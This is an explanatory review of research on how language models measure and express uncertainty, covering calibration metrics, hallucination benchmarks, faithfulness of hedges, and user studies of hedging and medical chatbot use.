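To compute the expected calibration error, a tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (80–90%, 90–100% and so on) and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of every single estimate:

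Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability that answer i is right, and y_i is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model labels 100 answers "90% sure" and gets 70 of them right. Its calibration error is 0.20, the gap between 90% and 70%. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25. The model would have got the same score by labelling every answer "50% sure". If it had labelled every answer "70% sure", its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would be (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.21.

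Labelling every answer "70% sure" still gives no discrimination. A model could instead label 50 of the answers "90% sure" and get 45 of those right, and label the other 50 "50% sure" and get 25 right. It would still have 70 right answers and a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would fall to 0.17. This is because the Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, while the calibration error measures only calibration. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability, which makes it useful for training.

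AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that gives every answer the same label scores 0.5, and a model scores 1 if all its right answers have higher confidence than all its wrong ones. The model with two labels scores 0.74, which is about typical of real methods. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions.

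With scores like these, a model that declines to answer when it is unsure also withholds many right answers. If the two-label model declined every question on which it was only 50% sure, its error rate would fall from 30% to 10%, but users would lose 25 of the 70 right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still lost about 28%, and it lost less than 5% only at 0.95 or above. They found no method that comes close to 0.95 on questions that depend on stored knowledge. They argue that companies won't accept such losses, so the companies' models guess. Much of the evidence comes from models like GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, though, and newer models vary widely in how much they guess.

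### How often 2026 models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as health, law and science. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model didn't get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

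Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54, with about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. Someone playing a quiz would prefer Fable, but someone asking about a medicine is probably better off with Carbon, which got fewer questions right but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. A low rate of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right isn't enough by itself. Argon didn't make the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

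These questions are deliberately hard, and models get everyday ones wrong much less often. Models have also improved quickly. The best ones scored only slightly above 0 when the test launched in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and the current version has dropped questions that had become too easy.

OpenAI's own figures are harder to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracked revisions to the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, which is a large variation for a rate of about 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document barely describes the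 test and doesn't even give the number of questions. The drop from Sol to Astra is large enough to believe, but users can't work out from these figures how often Astra will be wrong about their tablets.

### Probabilities for triage

Triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, is closer to what worried users ask for. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 decisions from 62 reconstructed patient cases. For each decision, the model divided its probability among asking for more information, advising self-care, and recommending either an ordinary appointment or urgent care. One model, TypeSafe's Jev, returns probabilities directly, while the other four wrote theirs as text. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

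| Model | Chose the right action | Calibration error | Brier score | Noticed missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.3% | 0.226 | 0.610 | 3 of 37 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.133 | 0.630 | 3 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 0.241 | 0.632 | 10 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6% | 0.203 | 0.667 | 4 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.317 | 0.793 | 0 of 37 |
| Same probabilities for every patient | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.730 | 0 of 37 |

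The baseline in the bottom row ignores the patient and gives everyone the same probabilities, based on how often each action was right in another part of the benchmark. It therefore always recommends an ordinary appointment with about 36% confidence, and is right about 36% of the time. This makes its calibration nearly perfect and far better than any real model's, but no patient should use it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right action most often but had the second-worst calibration error of the five models.

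All five models usually chose a course of care when they should have asked a question first. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it correctly flagged 36 of the 37 cases where it didn't, but it also wrongly flagged 54 of the other 98. The patients and the model were the same, so a model's stated probability depends heavily on how the developer asks the question.

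With so few cases, small gaps between the models mean little. The researchers also turned off or minimized the models' reasoning to keep replies fast, so an assistant that reasons first may do better. On a second task, judging the need for emergency care in 453 health conversations, Sol's calibration error was 0.069, less than a third of its error on the first. A company therefore can't assume that a model's calibration on one kind of question will hold for every other kind.

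### Whether the wording matches the confidence

In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. According to Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Such firm wording would be understandable if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. But if its answers changed between attempts, its replies left out uncertainty that a developer could have measured.

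Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, found a way to measure this mismatch. They split a reply into separate claims and give each one two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the claim is, going only by the wording. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Faithfulness is then

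F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

where N is the number of claims. Take a reply with two claims, both stated flatly, so that each has a decisiveness of 1. If the repeated answers always support the first claim but support the second only 60% of the time, the reply scores 1 − (0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.8. If the model adds "I think" to the second claim and readers take that to mean 60%, the reply scores 1.

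To compare models, the researchers average these scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged unless told to. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged on answers they gave consistently.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on 16 models and 10 sets of questions, sampling 20 extra answers each time. With no instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average faithfulness scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. The best simple instruction for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. More elaborate instructions, telling the model to reflect on its confidence before answering, improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

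More surprisingly, two methods meant to make confidence match accuracy made the wording much less faithful. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other. Developers who have corrected a model's confidence scores therefore still have to check its wording. The faithfulness scores are rough because another language model rates how decisive the wording is, and its ratings correlate with people's at only about 0.67.

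Training is another possible remedy. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add hedges that match how much their answers vary, without otherwise changing the answers.

Faithful wording tells the user how consistently a model gives an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that repeats a myth in all 20 samples counts as perfectly faithful when it states the myth without hedging. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They still think faithfulness is the more achievable goal, because a model only has to report its own state, not work out which of its beliefs are false. Hedging also withholds fewer correct answers than declining does. If a model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers and declines them all, it withholds about 60 correct ones.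 Hedging works well for trivia, but a hedged guess about a child's dose of medicine may be worse than no answer, since a parent might act on it.

### Hedges that follow the topic and the conversation

A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them unusually, as long as it used them consistently. If "perhaps" always went with 80% confidence, regular users could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each model, they calculated the average confidence behind each hedge on one set and checked whether it held on the others.

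The same hedge mostly didn't reflect a consistent level of confidence. On new questions from the same set, GPT-5's confidence differed from the hedge's usual level by an average of 11 percentage points. On other sets, the difference was 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's differences were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its confidence was so similar across hedges that readers could learn little from which one it used. Many models seemed to keep their hedges in a consistent order from weak to strong, but for several, that was largely because unhedged sentences stayed at the top. Without those sentences, Qwen3-32B's rank correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

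Petridis and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 translates between probability words and numbers quite consistently when asked, so vocabulary is probably not the main problem. Choosing the right word while answering a question seems to be much harder.

The roles in a conversation also affect how a model expresses uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and changed only the roles. In different versions, the model was an employee trying to impress the boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral version, most models used only words or only numbers to express uncertainty, or neither. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often with both a word and a percentage. People also hedge out of politeness to someone of higher rank, and the models apparently learned this pattern. The questions were no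 harder, so the extra hedges gave the reader no information about the answers.

Calibration also changed with the roles and with the academic field of the question. Some models' calibration errors reached 44%, and in some cases phrases like "I'm certain" appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The six models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. Until someone does, a developer should test whether an assistant hedges differently when the same question comes from a frightened user, a rude one or a doctor.

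### Finding the doubtful sentence in a long answer

Most research on confidence uses questions with one short answer, but people who ask about their health often get several paragraphs. Readers can easily miss one doubtful sentence among sound ones, and the faithfulness formula can still give the reply a high score. For example, a reply that makes twenty claims without hedging scores 0.98 if the model has full confidence in 19 of them and a confidence of 0.6 in the other.

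Suppose someone asks how to take iron tablets and a model replies, "Take them on an empty stomach if you can. Expect dark stools. Leave an hour between the tablet and a cup of tea. Keep going for three months after your blood count recovers. This information may be inaccurate, so please consult a healthcare professional." Suppose also that, when asked the same question repeatedly, the model gives the first three pieces of advice every time but says three months in only six out of ten answers, with the rest ranging from one to six months.

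The closing hedge applies to all four claims. If it leaves readers 70% confident in each, the reply's faithfulness is 0.75, compared with 0.90 without the hedge. The hedge casts doubt on the sound advice about tea and doesn't show that the three months is uncertain. A better ending would be: "I'm not sure about the three months. My answers vary from one month to six, and the right length depends on why your iron was low. Check your prescription or ask the pharmacist before you stop." The user then knows which part is doubtful, why, and what to check, and the other three instructions can stay as they are. The reason has to come from something the developer has measured, such as disagreement between samples, because a model asked to explain its doubt may invent an explanation.

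*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for long answers that highlights doubtful words, sentences or links between statements and ranks them by how likely they are to be unsupported. Clicking a highlight opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. The estimates come from signals that the model produces while writing, so the researchers needed an open model and used Qwen3-8B. To learn which signals go with unsupported claims, they used 7,059 pieces of its text that another model had checked with web searches. A company that only rents access to a closed model would need a substitute, such as comparing repeated answers claim by claim.

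Eighteen people, aged 18 to 26, used U-Lens to check one long answer and a simpler interface, which labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, to check another. They could make five checks per answer. U-Lens clearly helped them decide where to look. With the labels they spent an average of 1.75 checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They were right about whether a passage was correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

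The test also favoured the system, because Mei and colleagues chose answers that contained a fair number of errors, and better models make fewer. When errors are rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms, as in screening for a rare cancer. Suppose a reply has twenty claims, one of them false, and a detector catches 80% of false claims but also flags 20% of true ones. On average, it will flag 3.8 true claims for every 0.8 false ones, so only about one flag in six will be right. An assistant should therefore flag very few passages and give priority to those where an error could hurt someone.

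Highlighting also draws attention away from the unmarked text. Six participants worried that it broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that if the system failed to mark a sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Eight found the explanations too long or repetitive. A chatbot that marks a doubtful sentence should say that it may have missed others and keep its explanation about as short as the one for the iron tablets.

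## What users do when an assistant says it is unsure

An uncertainty statement is useful only if it changes what the user does. Someone who reads "I'm not sure about the three months" might check the prescription, ask a pharmacist or carry on as before. Researchers study this by giving people answers with and without signs of doubt and recording whether they follow the advice. A plain hedge usually makes people follow an assistant less, but it is much harder to get them to follow it less only when it is wrong.

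### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople wouldn't know the answers to. All participants could search the internet. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four were right and four were wrong.

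The three groups differed only in how the answers began. One group saw answers with no hedge. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | Plain answers | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
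| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

These figures are estimates from statistical models, so the last two rows don't average exactly to the one above them. Compared with plain answers, the first-person hedge significantly lowered agreement and confidence in the AI, and significantly raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge changed all three in the same directions but by less, and none of those changes was significant.

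Agreement and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") and the impersonal one ("It's not clear"), so we can't conclude that only the first works. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, cutting agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

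The first-person hedge may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% among those who never saw a hedge. Participants' explanations fit this reading. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the uncertainty on the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, which more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

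Much of the overreliance remained. On questions the AI got wrong, plain answers lowered people's accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%, and the first-person hedge recovered a little under half of that loss. One reason is that people given an answer by the AI mostly stopped looking for another. Those without AI said they had searched the internet themselves for 92.9% of their answers, compared with 19.1% in the group with plain answers. Hedges did prompt some checking, as people in the first-person group searched on 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

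### Less trust and better discrimination

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges still made users more accurate. The AI was no better than a coin toss, while people who worked without it got 74% right, so almost anything that made users ignore it would have helped.

The numbers in this table are invented and describe an assistant that is right half the time. When an assistant is more accurate than that, a general fall in trust can do harm.

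| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | All answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Hedges that lower trust in everything | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Hedges that improve discrimination | 88% | 32% | 60% |

Both kinds of hedge cut overall agreement from 80% to 60%, so a researcher who measured only that would rate them equally. But when a hedge lowers users' trust in everything, agreement drops by 20 points for right and wrong answers alike, and users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

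Now suppose the assistant is right on 90 of 100 questions. The general fall in trust makes users reject 18 more right answers and only 2 more wrong ones. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers makes them reject about 2 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if the user looks it up and finds the same thing, but the user may instead skip a medicine or make a needless trip to a clinic.

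The medical experiment allows a rough estimate of when random hedging does more harm than good. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging lowers overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 70%. The margins of error are wide, but current assistants should be well above both thresholds on everyday health questions, so their hedges help only if they fall mostly on wrong answers.

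### Wording matched to the model's confidence

People are poor at spotting wrong answers from the text alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to rate how likely an AI's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini to either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities.

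The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that there is "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

The researchers then had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of firmness with three lengths. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for this ability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.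 If an assistant says it is unsure but then gives a long explanation, the length may therefore undo the effect of the warning.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the AI's real accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than people who had read ordinary explanations. This is the best evidence here that hedging can do more than lower trust, but no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence.

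Matched wording helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but it left the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions unchanged. Across those experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell which answers to doubt but didn't know better ones. When an assistant hedges on a question the user can't answer, it should therefore also suggest where to check.

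### Marking words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A developer can also show uncertainty with colours or numbers, at different levels of detail. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three such displays on 192 people in the US. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. They could open the links in its answers or search the web.

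One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw each doubtful word shaded red, with darker shades for lower token probabilities. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty percentage on each. The last group saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final answer was right |
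|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Each claim and argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by almost the same amount for right and wrong answers, so people trusted the AI more in general. Perhaps they didn't question the unshaded words, a risk that U-Lens users had also raised. The shading was based on token probabilities, so a fluent false sentence may have had little red shading.

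The single bar made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked it. The diagram lowered their confidence further and reduced outside checking. With the diagram, people opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any markings, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

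People who saw the diagram checked less overall, but they searched on about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. This contrast was not clear in the group without markings. If people had found the errors by searching, the diagram would have saved them time without a drawback. But none of the displays improved accuracy or significantly changed how much more people agreed with right answers than with wrong ones.

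The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also differed in how they looked and where their estimates came from. The shading used token probabilities, while the diagram and the bar used numbers the model generated. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of these estimates, because the estimates in real products are often overconfident too. A display with better estimates might work better. Their participants were also already fairly sceptical. Without any markings, they followed 52% of the wrong answers, while the crowdworkers who saw plain answers in the earlier medical experiment followed about 67%.

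### Confidence labels and source icons

Companies could also put a small label under each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave the usual starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Each screenshot had a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, icons plus a sentence about whether the sources agreed, or none of these.

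On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers that showed high confidence at 3.77 and those that showed low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The researchers found no interaction between the two effects, so even if every right answer had shown high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, their ratings would have differed by only about 0.3 points. People made snap judgements of a screenshot they didn't have to act on, which may have made the effects smaller than they would be in real use.

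The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong, and it fell further if the chatbot had shown high confidence. Batteux and colleagues saw a similar reaction to officials who had been too sure about a vaccine. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, their trust no longer depended on which type of label they had seen, or whether they had seen one.

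Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 suggest one reason the labels had so little effect. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A label such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are right" would rule out most of these readings, but the developer would need to have measured that figure.

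In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said that knowing when an AI is unsure is important for health advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked answers. Most looked for more information online or read the sources. Warren and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

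### How tone, history and subject change reliance

The same hedge can have different effects depending on what surrounds it. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with 50 people playing a question-and-answer game. Players saw a question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They could rely on the AI, which won or lost them points, or choose to look the answer up later for no points. Because players never saw the full answer, the game measures how much people rely on an AI based on its opening words alone, and can't show whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

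In one experiment, players met one AI that usually sounded certain and another that usually sounded unsure. Both also used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". Players relied on those phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the unsure AI, presumably because they sounded confident by comparison. So the meaning of a hedge depends on how confident the speaker usually sounds, and readers also disagree about what verbal probability terms mean. A developer can't assume that "I think" will convey the same confidence from an assistant that hedges constantly as from one that hedges rarely.

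Constant hedging also puts people off. Only 39.8% of players were willing to work with the unsure AI again, compared with 74% for the confident one. This gives companies a commercial reason to make their assistants sound sure, even when a less confident assistant would inform users more accurately.

Players also relied on moderate phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at math. If so, an assistant may need to hedge more strongly on a dose calculation than on a question about patients' rights to have the same effect.

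In the game, friendly openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a friendlier style on 199 people, who answered six general-knowledge questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer was wrong on half of the questions. A warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further, while a neutral version gave the same information without the friendliness.

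When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed more with the warm one than with the neutral one. A company could therefore make its assistant riskier by changing only its personality. The answers contained no deliberate hedges, so the experiment doesn't show whether warmth would cancel out the effect of a hedge.

Yazan and colleagues also used a browser extension to record which web pages people visited. Whether someone checked an answer depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer. Some people checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. The real difference between these groups may be larger, because the researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, which removed careless participants but perhaps also some of the most trusting ones.

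Checking didn't always help either. People who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but those who visited ordinary websites did not. The researchers wrote most of the questions to have confusing or conflicting sources, so the result may not apply to looking up a dose on a leaflet. But an assistant can't assume that a hedge will make every user check, so the answer itself has to be safe to follow without checking.

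### Users and conditions not yet tested

None of these six experiments followed anyone beyond a single study. Real users return to the same assistant for months and learn how often its hedged answers are right. They may stop checking after finding ten hedged answers all correct, or stop believing anything the assistant writes after catching a confident mistake. The game suggests that people adjust to an assistant's habits within a few dozen questions, but its players never found out whether the AI was right about their own health.

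The stakes were also low. Participants earned a few dollars or pounds for answering questions that someone else had chosen. A person with a lump or a feverish child might check the assistant's answer far more carefully, but they might also seize on the reassuring part of a hedged answer.

The participants probably read better than many of the people who most need a clear warning. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited people with degrees, and two-thirds of those in the experiment on warmth had one. Kim and colleagues accepted only workers with a strong record, then discarded 38% of the responses for failing quality checks. Warren and colleagues matched their sample to US adults on education, but included only people who already used AI at least once a month. Someone who reads slowly might miss a hedge at the start of a long sentence, or might not realise that "it's unclear" refers to the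 answer and not to their question. All six experiments were in English. In a language where speakers routinely soften statements out of politeness, users may not take a soft phrase as a sign of doubt.

The answers and phrases also came from older systems, released between 2022 and 2025, and most of the experiments made about half the answers wrong so that there would be enough errors to study. People will see errors much less often with a current assistant and may stop looking for them. A more useful experiment would have people use a current assistant for several weeks, with errors left at their natural rate and the assistant hedging only when its measured confidence is low. It would count separately how many right and wrong answers people followed.

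## Questions, stated limits and conditional advice when facts are missing

The questions in the hedging experiments included all the facts needed to answer them. But people who ask about their own health often leave out an important fact because they don't know which facts matter. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) cites estimates that 75–80% of diagnoses are based on the patient's account alone. An assistant can therefore remove some of its uncertainty by asking the user a question.

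The assistant can also answer conditionally ("if X, go now; if not, do Y"), or say what it cannot know and refer the user to someone who can find out. The best choice depends on how dangerous a delay would be and whether the user can supply the missing fact.

### How chatbot users lost the right answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much goes wrong when a layperson consults a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical cases, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The cases included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

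Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK worked through up to two cases each, imagining they were the patient. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's.

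When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The controls did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Chatbot users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the controls, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

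The table shows how often each model answered correctly when given the full case, and how often it mentioned a relevant condition while chatting with a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in a chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

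On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but this fell to 69% when a participant described the case. Participants named a relevant condition in only about a third of their own answers, so more than half of the total drop came after the chatbot had mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

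To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 chats, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, on their own or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. Several participants asked narrow questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could answer. One participant deliberately held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

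The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One recommended an Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

Participants had the whole case on their screen, so those who left out symptoms must have either thought them unimportant or not bothered to type them. A real patient has more reason to be thorough than participants who weren't ill and earned £2.25, but has no doctor's summary to copy from. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Bean as saying, "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model".

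Better questions would mainly help the chatbot reach the right answer. Users can still come away without that answer, so the assistant also has to end with a clear conclusion, including which possibility it gives the most weight and what the user should do now. Even a model given all the facts can misjudge the urgency, as the bottom row of the table shows.

### Two descriptions of the same brain bleed

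In one case, the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants described the case to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised them to seek emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that this might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room.

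Nobody knows exactly why the replies differed, but a doctor would listen for the word "suddenly" because a severe headache that peaks within about a minute is a classic sign of a brain bleed. The participant who left the word out probably didn't know it mattered, and the chatbot could have asked how quickly the headache came on.

The missing word only partly excuses the reply, though. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency. The message already gave enough reason to send the person to hospital, so the chatbot should have done that before asking anything.

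### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers often use exam questions to check a medical model before release. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their cases from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. But in several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. An exam question gives the model the facts it needs, so it can't test whether the model would get them from a patient.

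The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations, telling it to use lay language and not to invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, considerably better than real people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

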